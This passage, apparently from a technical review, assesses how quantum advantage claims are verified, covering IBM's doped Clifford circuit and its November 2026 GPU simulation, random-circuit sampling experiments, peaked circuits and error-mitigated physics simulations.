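Algorithms that exploit noise discard parts of the calculation that errors would have obscured anyway. To match a fidelity of 0.38 over about 2,500 gates, such an algorithm has to work at an error rate of about 0.04% per gate. Martiel and colleagues report that published tests of one leading algorithm covered error rates only down to 6%. When they tried it on their own circuit with a limit of 256 terms, it reached the limit after four of the 73 layers.

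*Polynomial-Time Classical Simulation of Noisy Circuits with Naturally Fault-Tolerant Gates* (2024) proves that classical computers can efficiently sample from certain noisy Clifford circuits with few layers, in which only the input states and final measurements may be non-Clifford. The revised circuit is outside this class because it has T gates between its input and final measurements, and more layers than qubits.

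IBM's team also considered spoofing, which means getting a high cross-entropy score without simulating the circuit faithfully. They replaced T gates with S gates, which are easy to simulate. Each replacement multiplies the fidelity by about 0.85, so after about five the fidelity is close to the experiment's 0.38. Treating several T gates together allows about 12 replacements. Either way, about 300 T gates remain. The team tested the S-gate replacement on pieces of the circuit with 12 and 14 qubits, and did not rule out other forms of spoofing.

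The evidence about rank-width was the weakest. Without its T gates, the circuit makes a stabilizer state that can be described by a graph, and rank-width measures how complicated the connections between parts of that graph are. Martiel and colleagues divided the 64 qubits into two groups in 100 million random ways and calculated the entanglement between the groups. The lowest value was 27 bits, but the sample covered only about one in 10¹¹ of the possible divisions. The researchers acknowledged that this cannot prove a lower bound, but argued that an attacker would have the same trouble finding a better division.

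In any case, a width of 27 was too small to make the circuit hard to simulate by itself. They concluded that a simulator using this division would need at least 2²⁷ operations, or about 134 million, which a laptop can do in a second. They also cite a running time that grows as 2^(2*r*) for a width of *r*, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations for *r* = 27. A single H100 could do that many within hours. The rest of the difficulty had to come from the T gates, which the search did not include.

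### The simulation of November 2026

IBM's team posted the revised circuit on the Quantum Advantage Tracker on 11 September. Two months later, rank-width methods had made it possible to simulate the circuit classically. Qiu and colleagues adapted code that K. Renaud had released, which came from earlier work calculating the exact probabilities of IBM's 1,389 bitstrings. Their program generates its own samples.

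The method relies on the fact that a graph can have many connections but little entanglement. In a graph state, every line between two qubits reverses the sign of an amplitude if both qubits are 1. Suppose qubits with values *x*₁ and *x*₂ are on the left, qubits with values *y*₁ and *y*₂ are on the right, and each left qubit has a line to each right qubit. The four lines together contribute the sign

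(−1)^((x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂))

The left qubits affect this sign only through whether *x*₁ + *x*₂ is odd or even. A program can therefore add up the left qubits' contributions and continue with a table of two entries, one for odd and one for even. The cut rank is the number of independent yes-or-no facts of this kind, which is one here. With a cut rank of *r*, the table needs 2^*r* entries, however many lines connect the two sides.

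To include the T gates, the program adds an extra simulated qubit for each. It starts the extra qubit at 0 and applies a controlled-NOT gate from the data qubit, which turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into

α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

It then projects the extra qubit onto ⟨0| + e^(iπ/4)⟨1|. This leaves the data qubit in α|0⟩ + e^(iπ/4)β|1⟩, the same state a T gate would produce. In a laboratory, the projection would succeed only some of the time, but a program can calculate it directly.

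Everything before the projections is a Clifford circuit, so the 64 data qubits and 314 extra qubits are in a stabilizer state described by a graph with 378 vertices. The program removes the vertices one at a time, adding up their contributions. The largest cut rank during this process, called the width, depends on the order of removal. The best known order has a width of 36, compared with 64 for the ring version of the sweep.

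Qiu and colleagues sliced the calculation into four parts, which reduced the largest table to 2³⁴ entries, or 128 GiB. This just fits on one NVIDIA H200 GPU. Each GPU drew samples by the batch method used in the estimate for the first circuit, but with the first 44 output bits chosen at random and the last 20 left open. Each batch of about a million amplitudes took 4.9 seconds. Computing a single amplitude with the sweep would have taken more than a thousand years on 1,024 GPUs.

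To measure the error from choosing the first 44 bits uniformly, Qiu and colleagues picked 64 of the 1,389 samples before the run and recalculated the batches for those samples with higher numerical precision.

| | IBM's processor | Eight H200 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,389 | 1,389 |
| Fidelity, 95% lower bound | 0.349 | 0.908 |
| Cross-entropy score | 0.390(34) | 1.009(38) |
| Time | 870 seconds | 864 seconds |

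The processor's fidelity describes a physical state, while the GPUs' fidelity describes the state that would give the program's output distribution if measured. Both limit how far the samples can be from ideal ones. With only 64 test batches, the classical bound could not have exceeded 0.911, so the true value is probably higher.

Qiu and colleagues regard the running times as equal because theirs excludes the time spent queueing for the computer and starting the software. But their samples are much better than they needed to be. A program could match the certified fidelity by calculating just 485 of them, which would take about five minutes at the measured speed.

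This refutes Martiel and colleagues' estimate that the task was infeasible for current tensor-network and stabilizer-based algorithms. They had treated entanglement and T gates as separate obstacles, each blocking a different family of methods. The November simulation combines the two families and exploits the fact that the error checks forced most of the T gates into the last layers.

### Why late T gates are easy

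Qiu and colleagues proved a limit on the width that shows the effect of position. Divide the circuit into an early part and a late part at any layer. Then

width ≤ κ + *e* + 1 + *g*

where κ is the number of independent T gates in the early part and *e* is the largest entanglement, in bits, that the early Clifford gates create between the two sides of a sweep along the qubits. The number *g* counts the late CZ gates that cross from one side to the other. For a division after layer 52, the limit is 2 + 31 + 1 + 22 = 56. More careful counting lowers it to 43, and the best known order does better still, at 36.

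The late T gates do not appear in the formula. Each adds a dot to the graph and slightly increases the running time, but none makes the largest table bigger.

As a test, Qiu and colleagues moved some of the T gates to random places in the first half of the circuit, ignoring the error checks. The best order found in a one-minute search had a width of 39 before the change and 54 with 36 T gates in the first half. With only six T gates there, the width already exceeded the limit of about 40 that their program can handle.

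Within a week of receiving their samples, on 10 November, IBM's team posted the circuit with 35 T gates in its first 35 layers. Of these gates, 34 are independent, compared with one in the first half of the revised circuit. The best order that Qiu and colleagues found has a width of 61, which requires a table of about 18 million terabytes.

That width is again the result of a search, not a proved minimum. Even for the revised circuit, Qiu and colleagues could prove only that the smallest possible width is between 10 and 36. They suggest several ways to attack the new circuit, including a stabilizer decomposition of only the early T gates. By the conjectured formula, 35 T gates need at least about 250 terms. If each term were as easy to handle as the revised circuit, the work would in the best case increase a few hundredfold, which a large GPU cluster could handle. Nobody knows whether the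 terms would be that easy, and in late November Qiu and colleagues still called it an open question whether the new circuit resists classical attack.

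## How other sampling experiments were checked

Most earlier sampling experiments offered weaker evidence of accuracy than IBM's certificate, because their teams inferred the fidelity of the hard circuit from easier circuits. Several of them have nevertheless gone longer without being matched by classical computers.

### Google's Sycamore experiment

In October 2019, Google's team reported in *Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor* that its 53-qubit Sycamore processor had sampled a random circuit a million times in about 200 seconds. The circuit had 20 cycles, each with a layer of one-qubit gates and a layer of two-qubit gates. The team estimated that Summit, a leading supercomputer, would need about 10,000 years to do the same.

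IBM objected at once. A full list of the 2⁵³ amplitudes takes about 72 petabytes (72,000 terabytes), too much for Summit's working memory. *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits* (Pednault, 2019) proposed keeping the list on Summit's disks. IBM said this would give far higher fidelity than Sycamore's and take two and a half days, though that time was also only an estimate.

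Sycamore's cross-entropy score was about 0.002. Google's team could not calculate the ideal probabilities for the hardest circuits, so they inferred the score from simplified ones. The paper's *Supplementary information* (2019) describes "patch" circuits, in which the team removed every two-qubit gate between two groups of qubits. A classical computer can then simulate each group separately, and multiplying the groups' scores gives an estimate for the whole circuit. In "elided" circuits, the team kept some of the gates between the groups, up to 13 in the largest case. They also predicted the fidelity from the error rates of individual components, and the estimates agreed.

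Pan and Zhang (2021), in *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits*, pointed out that nobody had directly verified the samples from circuits with 14 or more cycles. *Verifying quantum supremacy experiments with multiple amplitude tensor network contraction* (2022) then verified such samples with a new method that stores intermediate results and reuses them for millions of amplitudes, which reduces the computation at least a thousandfold. According to Hangleiter, the directly calculated score matched Google's estimate to within the error bars. This is the best evidence so far that simplified circuits can give the right answer.

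Progress in classical simulation confirmed Sycamore's accuracy but removed its quantum advantage, as it did for IBM's first circuit. Classical computers first matched Sycamore's samples about two years after the announcement. *Leapfrogging Sycamore* later reported a simulation on 1,432 GPUs that was seven times faster than the processor and had a higher score.

### Zuchongzhi 3.0 and Helios

Zuchongzhi 3.0 is a 105-qubit superconducting processor built at the University of Science and Technology of China. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing a New Benchmark in Quantum Computational Advantage with 105-qubit Zuchongzhi 3.0*, ran random circuits on 83 of its qubits for 32 cycles. When they split the circuit into four patches, they measured a fidelity of 0.00030, close to the 0.00033 predicted from component error rates. They predicted the full circuit's fidelity, 0.00025, from the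 same error rates.

To test the method, the team ran 31-qubit circuits that a classical computer could simulate in full. On average, the four-patch circuits had 1.05 times the fidelity of the full ones, as expected because they have slightly fewer gates. Applying the method to 83 qubits is still an extrapolation. The team collected 410 million bitstrings, well above the 16 million that Hangleiter's 1/F² rule requires at this fidelity, so the data could support a direct test if anyone found a way to calculate the ideal probabilities.

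Quantinuum's Helios uses 98 barium ions as qubits and moves them so that any two can interact. In *Helios*, Ransford, Allman and colleagues (2025) report an error of 0.08% per two-qubit gate, about a fifth of Zuchongzhi 3.0's. The paper appeared in *Nature* in June 2026.

The team estimated the fidelity by mirror benchmarking, in which a 26-layer test consists of 13 random layers followed by their inverses. An error in the second half might cancel the same error in the first, which would make the fidelity estimate too high. The team prevented this by twirling with new random gates in every run. They also started from random bitstrings, because the machine may misread 0s and 1s at different rates.

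The results followed a simple formula based on the number of gates. For 98 qubits and 26 layers it gives

(1 − 0.00053)⁹⁸ × (1 − 1.25 × 0.0020)^(49 × 24.9) ≈ 0.045

The first factor covers preparing and reading the qubits, and the second covers the 49 gates in each layer. The error of 0.0020 (0.20%) per gate is higher than 0.08% because it includes errors in idle qubits. The 1.25 converts between two definitions of gate error, and 24.9 replaces 26 to correct for effects at the ends of the mirrored circuit.

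Mirror benchmarking needs no classical simulation, so it works at any size. Its weakness is that it tests a circuit with a single known correct output string instead of the hard circuit itself.

Trapped ions are also slow. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) notes that Quantinuum's earlier 56-qubit machine, H2, took 80 milliseconds per layer of two-qubit gates, compared with about 20 nanoseconds on Google's processors. Most of the published H2 circuits have only 20 bitstrings each, which limits statistical tests. High fidelity partly makes up for the small samples, since about 500 bitstrings would be enough to distinguish the output from noise at a fidelity of 0.045.

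### The Nighthawk run

In September 2026, a team led by the company BlueQubit announced a random circuit experiment on Nighthawk r2, a 120-qubit IBM processor available through the cloud. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which used 61 qubits, IBM's standard software and no special calibration. The main circuit had 36 cycles and 918 CZ gates, and the processor produced a million samples in 19 seconds.

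The team estimated the fidelity with patch circuits and mirrored circuits. The two methods agreed at every depth the team tested from 20 to 40 cycles. A curve fitted to the mirrored-circuit data gives a fidelity of 0.0023 at 36 cycles, although the individual measurements at that depth were slightly lower, between 0.0018 and 0.0022.

The agreement is good evidence because the methods work so differently, but both tests leave out some of the full circuit's gates. The three-patch circuits omit 12 to 14 of the 102 connections between qubits, and the team left gates out of the mirrored circuits as well to make the two comparable. The full circuit uses each connection nine times, so about 117 of its 918 CZ gates are missing from both tests. At the processor's median error of 0.19% per CZ gate, including them would lower the fidelity by about a fifth, to roughly 0.0018.

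| Experiment | Qubits | Two-qubit gates | Fidelity | How the team checked it | Classical simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore, 2019 | 53 | 430 in 20 layers | about 0.002 | simplified circuits, component errors | faster than the processor |
| Zuchongzhi 3.0 | 83 | 32 layers | 0.00025 | patch circuits, component errors | none reported |
| Helios | 98 | 1,274 in 26 layers | 0.045 | mirrored circuits | none reported |
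| Nighthawk r2 | 61 | 918 in 36 layers | about 0.002 | patch and mirrored circuits | none reported |
| IBM's revised circuit | 64 | 2,336 in 73 layers | at least 0.349 | certificate from the Clifford version | as fast as the processor |

### What the 110 years assumes

Sedrakyan and colleagues estimate that Frontier would need about 110 years to match the million samples. At a fidelity of 0.0023, a classical program has to draw only 2,300 of them from the ideal distribution. Rejection sampling needs about ten probabilities for each, and one probability would take the whole of Frontier about 1.8 days:

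1,000,000 × 0.0023 × 10 × 1.8 days ≈ 110 years

The estimate calculates every probability from scratch and assumes unlimited memory. With unlimited memory, IBM's proposal for Sycamore would be much faster. A program could store all 2⁶¹ amplitudes and take them through the circuit once. Each of the 61 × 36 one-qubit gates requires two multiplications per amplitude, while the CZ gates only reverse signs, so the total is

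2 × 61 × 36 × 2⁶¹ ≈ 10²² operations

This is about as much work as Sedrakyan and colleagues' method needs for a single amplitude, but it produces all of them. At the speed they assume for Frontier, it would take about three days. But Frontier could not hold the list, which would fill about 18,000 petabytes, 24 times the capacity of its memory and storage combined.

The 110 years is therefore the time for one method, not a lower limit. Sedrakyan and colleagues acknowledge that reusing intermediate results would reduce the work and limited memory would increase it. Reuse greatly shortens the estimated times for older experiments. Their formula gives 14 days for Sycamore, whereas Gao and colleagues estimate 1.6 seconds on the same supercomputer. For an earlier 60-qubit Zuchongzhi circuit, the formula gives 1.6 years, whereas Gao and colleagues estimate 55 seconds if Frontier could use all its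 storage as memory.

Zuchongzhi 3.0 and Helios have a much larger margin. Even with unlimited memory, Frontier would need tens of thousands of years to compute the full list of amplitudes through Zuchongzhi 3.0's 83-qubit circuit, and more than a billion years for Helios's 98-qubit circuit.

### A million noisy samples or 1,389 good ones

The Nighthawk run and IBM's revised circuit have nearly opposite strengths:

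| | Nighthawk r2 | IBM's revised circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,000,000 | 1,389 |
| Sampling time | 19 seconds | about 14 minutes |
| Fidelity | about 0.002, inferred from simplified circuits | at least 0.349, certified |
| Ideal samples needed to imitate the output | 2,300 | 485 |
| Samples needed to distinguish the output from noise | about 190,000 | about 8 |
| Classical sampling | estimated at 110 years | done in 14.4 minutes on eight GPUs |

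If someone could calculate the ideal probabilities of all million Nighthawk strings, the cross-entropy score would have a standard error of about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001. A score of 0.0023 would be only 2.3 standard errors above zero, which is suggestive but not conclusive. IBM's 1,389 strings scored 0.390(34), more than 11 standard errors above zero.

Testing the Nighthawk output would also take far more work than imitating it, since testing requires calculating a million probabilities instead of 23,000. Hangleiter points out that noisy experiments generally have this problem. Low fidelity makes the samples easier to imitate without making any single ideal probability easier to calculate.

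The structure that made IBM's certificate possible also helped classical programmers simulate the circuit. Random circuits lack this structure, so programmers have less to exploit, but there is also no comparable way to certify the fidelity.

### Scoring well without simulating the circuit

A low cross-entropy score is also a problem because a classical program may be able to match it without simulating the full circuit. The program deletes the gates between two groups of qubits, simulates each group separately and joins the resulting strings. The fidelity of the result is tiny, but its score can be much higher than its fidelity because each group still behaves somewhat like the corresponding part of the real circuit.

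Hangleiter and others have worked out when the score is a reliable estimate of the fidelity. If the error rate per qubit and layer is below *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of qubits and *c* is a constant that depends on the type of circuit, the score and the fidelity fall together as the circuit gets deeper. Above this threshold, the fidelity falls faster than the score, so the score increasingly overstates it. Hangleiter places Google's 2019 experiment at the threshold and the later ones below it. The calculation assumes that errors are local and depend little on the circuit. The teams tested this assumption by measuring their gates separately and together.

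Sedrakyan and colleagues tried the cheat on their own type of circuit. The best version they found scored 0.00022, a tenth of the processor's score, with an uncertainty almost as large as the 0.00022 itself. On the previous Nighthawk chip, which had more noise, some versions reached the processor's score. The new result rules out this family of cheats but not others.

### Circuits with a known answer

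A more direct test is to run a circuit whose answer its designer already knows. Aaronson and Zhang (2024) proposed "peaked" circuits for this in *On verifiable quantum advantage with peaked circuit sampling*. These circuits look random but produce one particular string with unusually high probability. The designer keeps the string secret and checks whether it turns up.

If a perfect machine would produce the string with a probability of 10%, a real machine with a fidelity of 1% would produce it about once in 1,000 runs. With 60 qubits, a random guess would be right about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. The test doesn't require a noise model, a classical simulation or trust in the operator.

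The hard part is creating the peak without leaving clues to it in the circuit. Aaronson and Zhang studied circuits with layers of random gates followed by layers that a computer adjusts to create a peak. Zhang (2025), in *Complexity and hardness of random peaked circuits*, found that this adjustment alone cannot produce circuits too large to simulate, and proposed joining smaller pieces together. Deshpande, Fefferman, Ghosh and colleagues use error-correcting codes instead. *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits* (2025) presents another large-scale construction but calls its advantage "heuristic" because nobody knows whether hardness results for random peaked circuits apply to it.

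In May 2026, the Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* page listed three solutions to one peaked circuit, all of which found the correct string. IBM's quantum solution took 830 seconds, of which 633 were on the same processor as the doped Clifford experiment and 197 were classical processing. BlueQubit's classical method took 2,400 seconds on one H100 GPU, but a classical method from IBM took 38 seconds, about 22 times faster than the quantum solution. The correct string confirmed the quantum answer but didn't show that a quantum computer was needed to find it.

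Other attempts to hide secrets in quantum circuits have also failed. In two schemes that Hangleiter describes, both based on a simpler type of circuit, attackers found the secret from the circuit's description. He considers it an open question whether any scheme of this kind will work.

### Measuring the sampled state itself

In *Verifiable measurement-based quantum random sampling with trapped ions* (2025), Ringbauer, Hinsche and colleagues made states whose fidelity they could measure directly. They prepared cluster states, which are graph states with the qubits connected in a grid. Measuring each qubit in a suitably random direction produces samples that should be hard to imitate when the grid is large. Measuring stabilizers of the same state gives its fidelity.

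Ringbauer and colleagues' two measurements differ only in the final one-qubit operations, so they measure the fidelity of the same state that produces the hard samples. IBM has to infer that fidelity from the fidelity of a different state. Ringbauer and colleagues still have to trust the measuring equipment, but they don't need a theorem about harmless faults.

Their largest grid was only 4 × 4, and a laptop can easily handle its 65,536 amplitudes. Larger states of this kind are not always hard to simulate either. Qiu and colleagues simulated IBM's earlier 70-qubit experiment exactly.

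Another method, Bell sampling, tests the machine using the hard samples themselves. The machine prepares two copies of a random circuit's output state and measures each pair of matching qubits to see which of four Bell states it is in. One of the four changes sign if the two qubits swap places. A run counts as +1 if an even number of pairs are in this state, and −1 otherwise. The average over many runs equals the state's purity, which measures how free of noise it is. The fidelity of each copy is roughly the square root of the purity, so a fidelity of 0.3 would give an average of about 0.09. A few hundred runs would be enough to distinguish this from zero. Hangleiter notes that the method relies on the same noise assumptions as cross-entropy benchmarking, and that a dishonest operator could easily fake the results.

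### Hangleiter's assessment

Hangleiter concludes that random circuit experiments have achieved quantum advantage. When he informally asked other researchers, fewer than half agreed. He believes many of them remembered the simulation of Sycamore but had not followed the larger experiments since. As of September 2026, he knew of no simulation of any other random circuit experiment.

Boson sampling experiments, which use light, have fared worse. Hangleiter writes that classical computers have simulated all but one of them. Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Advantage*, leave the main version of boson sampling out of their review of classical simulations, largely because its results are hard to verify and have few practical uses.

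Hangleiter's argument depends on defining the task carefully. Sampling from any state with at least a given fidelity is too easy. If all the amplitudes of a random circuit's ideal state are made equal in size but keep their phases, the new state has a fidelity of π/4, or about 0.785, with the ideal state. Measuring the new state gives uniformly random bits, so coin flips would meet this definition at IBM's certified fidelity of 0.349.

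Hangleiter therefore requires the sampler to commit to a state before learning whether to measure X, Y or Z on each qubit. Coin flips fail this requirement, because the only state that gives random bits for every choice is pure noise. Most experiments measured each hard circuit in only one way, so one has to assume that other measurements would have worked equally well. He considers this assumption reasonable, because one-qubit gates have low error rates and the teams saw no sign that later gates affected the preparation of the state.

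He argues that estimates of accuracy from smaller circuits, simplified circuits and component errors are unlikely to agree by coincidence. He compares this evidence with that for the Higgs boson and gravitational waves, which also relied on models of the equipment and its noise. The direct check of Sycamore's score supports his argument, but it is the only case where anyone has calculated the score of one of these random circuits at full size.

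The objection he takes most seriously is that the theoretical evidence that sampling is hard for classical computers applies to nearly perfect circuits, while real fidelities are often below 1%. He replies mainly that sustained efforts have failed to find an efficient algorithm for noisy circuits. This is reasonable evidence, but it is weaker for Nighthawk, whose circuit is new and only slightly larger than ones that classical methods can probably handle. Helios has the strongest case of these random circuit experiments, with by far the highest fidelity and the largest margin over known classical methods.

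Hangleiter compares today's quantum advantage experiments to the tests of Bell's inequality in the 1980s. Those tests showed that entangled particles are more strongly correlated than any theory without faster-than-light influences could explain. They left some contrived loopholes, which physicists closed later. He sees two loopholes in the quantum advantage experiments. Noise limits how far they can grow, and nobody can efficiently verify their output without trusting the operator.

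He regards IBM's experiment as an early step towards closing the verification loophole for people who trust the operator. Even before the simulation of the revised circuit in November, he called the experiment's practical advantage "outstanding", meaning still to be shown.

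## The two physics simulations announced the same day

IBM's claim of 30 July rested on three papers. The doped Clifford paper was about sampling, while the other two estimated physical quantities. *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (Leviatan, Watad and colleagues, 2026) tracked the magnetization of a periodically driven magnet on up to 74 qubits. The team came from the Tel Aviv quantum software company Qedma, the Japanese research institute RIKEN, BlueQubit and IBM. *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification* (Barron, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) used 56 qubits to measure how a small disturbance spreads. IBM ran that study with the Milan company Algorithmiq and several universities.

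In both studies, each answer is a single number, the average of a measurement over many runs. Such an average can be easy to calculate even when a circuit's samples are hard to imitate. *Probing the classical complexity of quantum dynamics experiments* (Schuster and Elben, 2026) gives random circuits as the extreme case. Sampling from them is probably hard, but the average of a simple measurement is so close to zero that zero is a good estimate.

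The hardness theorems for sampling therefore don't apply here, and both teams rely on the failure of the classical methods they tried, which is a weaker argument. In 2023, IBM used 127 qubits to estimate averages for a driven magnet, in circuits too large for exact simulation. Approximate classical methods later calculated the same averages orders of magnitude faster, with errors below 0.01.

### Error mitigation

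Noise usually pulls an average towards zero. Error mitigation estimates what the average would have been without noise by combining the results of many noisy runs.

One method, zero-noise extrapolation, deliberately increases the noise and uses the measurements to estimate the result at zero noise. Suppose the true average is 0.8 and the machine's noise halves it to 0.4. Doubling the noise halves the measured average again, to 0.2. An exponential curve through the two measurements gives the true value of 0.8 at zero noise, but a straight line gives 0.6. The answer depends on the assumed curve, so the method can be biased.

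Probabilistic error cancellation has no such bias if the experimenters know the noise exactly. Suppose a gate wrongly flips a qubit in 10% of runs, which shrinks the average of Z to 0.8 of its true value *z*. The experimenters add an X gate in a random 10% of runs, multiply the results of those runs by −1.25, and multiply the rest by 1.25. The average is then

0.9 × 1.25 × 0.8*z* + 0.1 × (−1.25) × (−0.8*z*) = *z*

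The larger weights also magnify random fluctuations, so reaching the same precision takes about 1.6 (1.25²) times as many runs. Each gate adds its own factor, and the factors multiply. A circuit of 1,000 gates with a flip rate of 0.2% each needs about 3,000 times as many runs.

### Oscillations in a driven magnet

Leviatan and colleagues arranged the qubits in the pattern of IBM's chip, a lattice of hexagons with an extra qubit on each side. Each qubit stands for a tiny magnet that can point up (0) or down (1). One cycle of the drive rotates every qubit about the X and Z axes and makes neighbouring qubits interact. The magnetization is the average of Z over all the qubits, so it starts at 1 when they all point up.

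A driven system normally absorbs energy until its magnetization disappears. With the chosen rotation angles, however, the magnet settles into a long-lived intermediate state, which physicists call prethermal. Its magnetization oscillates with a period of about four cycles. The team had already seen these oscillations in exact classical simulations of up to 35 qubits, but they weakened as the system grew. The team wanted to know whether the oscillations would survive in a very large system.

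Without error mitigation, the 51-qubit results lost accuracy by the fourth cycle. Qedma's software, QESEM, used probabilistic error cancellation to extend them to cycle 16. Beyond that, this method needed too many runs, but zero-noise extrapolation reached cycle 30.

The classical methods failed earlier:

| Method | Reliable up to about | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor network for the state, on an H100 GPU | cycle 12 | magnetization drifted upwards, which is physically implausible |
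| Sparse Pauli paths, on the Fugaku supercomputer | cycle 7 | two versions disagreed with each other |
| Tensor network for the measured operator | cycle 7 | approximation errors built up |

The tensor network for the state resembles a matrix product state, but its arrays are connected like the qubits on the chip. The program uses an approximation called belief propagation to calculate averages from the arrays. The results from two versions with different limits on array size agreed until about cycle 12 and then diverged.

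The sparse Pauli-path method instead carries the measured Z operator backwards through the circuit. Each rotation can split a Pauli operator into two, as a T gate does. To limit the number of operators, the program discards those that have small coefficients or act on many qubits. RIKEN's team kept about 10¹² operators on 12,888 of Fugaku's computers. Around cycle 15, both versions of the calculation still had a maximum where the quantum data had a minimum.

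In a 21-qubit test, the program reproduced the late oscillations only when it kept roughly 10% to 20% of all possible Pauli operators. The same share for 51 qubits would be about 10³⁰ operators, a billion billion times as many as Fugaku held. This number is good evidence that a larger run of the same program wouldn't work, although a different method of choosing operators might need far fewer.

The team also tried correcting the results of a matrix product state simulation with a factor fitted to smaller systems. Some of the corrected curves looked like the quantum data at 51 qubits, but they still changed when the arrays grew, and the correction didn't carry over consistently to 74 qubits.

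### How far the checks reach

The unbiased quantum results agreed with the classical ones up to about cycle 11. From there to cycle 16, the unbiased results were the main check on the extrapolated ones, and the two agreed within their statistical errors. In its press release on the study, IBM (2026) says the unbiased approach provides "guaranteed accuracy", but the guarantee depends on an accurate model of the machine's noise.

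Beyond cycle 16, the team relied on extrapolation. They tested it on smaller systems with known answers and with different amounts of added noise. They also repeated selected cycles on Quantinuum's H2 and Helios, whose trapped ions have very different errors from IBM's superconducting qubits. On those machines they amplified the noise by gate folding, which means running a gate, then its inverse, then the gate again. The results agreed with IBM's within statistical error. This makes a fault specific to IBM's hardware unlikely, but PostQuantum points out that the repeat covered only selected points of the 51-qubit experiment, not the 74-qubit one.

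To decide whether the oscillations survive, Leviatan and colleagues fitted their amplitude to

A(N) = a e^(−√N/ξ) + c

where *N* is the number of qubits and *c* is the amplitude that would remain in an infinitely large system. The exact simulations alone gave *c* = 0.0073, with a 68% interval from −0.0037 to 0.012, which includes zero. Adding the quantum results for 51 and 74 qubits gave 0.0096, with an interval from 0.0081 to 0.011.

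The quantum data therefore added something the small simulations could not supply. But the interval covers only statistical error and assumes that the formula is right. The remaining amplitude is only about 0.01, so an extrapolation error of a few thousandths could change the answer if the error varied over the four-cycle period. The team limits its conclusion to narrow, ladder-like pieces of the lattice and says that a truly two-dimensional system needs further work.

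IBM described the oscillations in its blog post as "new quantum phenomena that classical methods missed". This is misleading, because exact classical simulations had already found the oscillations in smaller systems. The new finding is how slowly they weaken as the system grows.

### The operator Loschmidt echo

Barron and colleagues measured an echo. Their machine runs a circuit, slightly disturbs some of the qubits, and runs the circuit in reverse. Without the disturbance, everything would return to its starting point. The operator Loschmidt echo measures how much of a chosen operator *O* comes back:

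S_δ = (1/2ⁿ) Tr(O_U V_δ† O_U V_δ), where O_U = U†OU

*U* is the circuit, O_U is the operator after spreading through it, and V_δ rotates each disturbed qubit by an angle δ. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and dividing by 2ⁿ gives an average over all states. In the laboratory, the team started from random states in which *O* had a known value, +1 or −1, measured *O* at the end, and averaged the product of the initial and final values.

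The echo is 1 when δ is 0. If *O* is a Z on one qubit and the disturbance rotates that qubit about X, the echo is cos δ, or 0.955 at δ = 0.3. If *O* has spread into a single Pauli operator that does not commute with the rotations on ten disturbed qubits, the echo is 0.955¹⁰, or about 0.63. A lower echo shows that the operator has spread further.

In the main experiment, *O* was a Z on each of 12 qubits. The circuit had 72 layers and 1,488 CZ gates. It would have reversed itself completely, but a few extra rotations by an angle η prevented this. The designers chose this arrangement to make approximate classical methods disagree while leaving a signal strong enough to measure.

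The team used global rescaling to remove the noise. They measured the echo at δ = 0, where the true answer is 1, and divided the other results by that measurement. If the machine returned 0.5 at δ = 0 and 0.35 at δ = 0.3, the corrected echo would be 0.7. This assumes that noise shrinks the echo by the same factor at both angles.

### Conflicting classical answers

When η was small, a tensor network with belief propagation agreed with the quantum result. At larger η, it did not converge, even with 160 GPU-hours per value. A Monte Carlo version of Pauli propagation, which follows a random selection of up to 500 million Pauli operators, disagreed with the quantum result at small η but seemed to agree from η = 3π/10 upwards. Barron and colleagues warn that this method ignores some interference between operators, so even that agreement may not mean much.

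According to IBM, methods from at least three leading classical simulation groups gave inconsistent answers. Results that the Quantum Advantage Tracker listed in May 2026, for earlier versions of the problem, show the size of the disagreement:

| Circuit | IBM processors, rescaled | Monte Carlo | Tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 qubits, 648 gates | 0.824 | 0.808 | 0.822 |
| 49 qubits, 1,296 gates | 0.649 to 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.882 |
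| 70 qubits, 1,872 gates | 0.673 | 0.614 | 0.874 |

The three methods nearly agree on the smallest circuit. On the larger two, the tensor network's values are far from the others. The Monte Carlo calculation for 70 qubits took 32 minutes on an Apple laptop processor, compared with 74 minutes on IBM's machine. None of the methods' results has an error bar, so the difference of 0.06 between the Monte Carlo and IBM results doesn't show which is more accurate.

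In its press release with Algorithmiq, IBM (2026) emphasizes that the problem had withstood eight months of open challenge. Algorithmiq (2025) did announce the problem on 12 November 2025, but the echo circuits on the tracker in May 2026 had 49 or 70 qubits, so challengers had much less time with the paper's 56-qubit circuit.

### Agreement across different noise

Barron and colleagues tested the rescaled result by changing the noise. They ran the circuit on the IBM Boston processor with normal and slower CZ gates, on the IBM Pittsburgh processor, and with two patterns of artificial noise. The uncorrected echoes differed by up to a factor of two, but the rescaled ones agreed within 0.03. IBM counts these five settings on two processors as "effectively five quantum computers".

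A bias that grows with the noise should have made the five results disagree, so their agreement is useful evidence against such a bias. It cannot rule out a bias that all five settings share, so the results could all be further from the true answer than their spread of 0.03. Rescaling gave slightly high values in shallower circuits with known answers, and it could have done the same in the main circuit.

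The team also used probabilistic error cancellation to obtain unbiased estimates with error bars. They first learned a detailed model of the processor's noise and tested its predictions on a Clifford version of the circuit. The error bars accounted for statistical error, uncertainty in the noise model, and a small bias from leaving less important errors uncorrected. All the estimates agreed with reliable classical results within the error bars.

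However, these estimates covered only circuits with one-third and two-thirds as many layers as the main one. The deeper of the two took about four hours of processor time for each disturbance angle. Barron and colleagues say the main circuit would need somewhat better hardware. The study therefore has error bars only for circuits that classical methods can handle, and relies on agreement between heuristic estimates for the rest.

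The doped Clifford certificate derives a lower bound for the hard circuit from a measurement and stated assumptions about the noise, whereas consistency checks make a result more believable without limiting its error. Error cancellation is closer to a certificate because its accuracy also depends on noise assumptions that experimenters can test separately. It gives an accurate average even when the state's fidelity is low. At the median CZ error of 0.15%, only about 11% of runs of the echo circuit would be free of CZ errors, but error cancellation might still recover the average.

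### Classical replies since July

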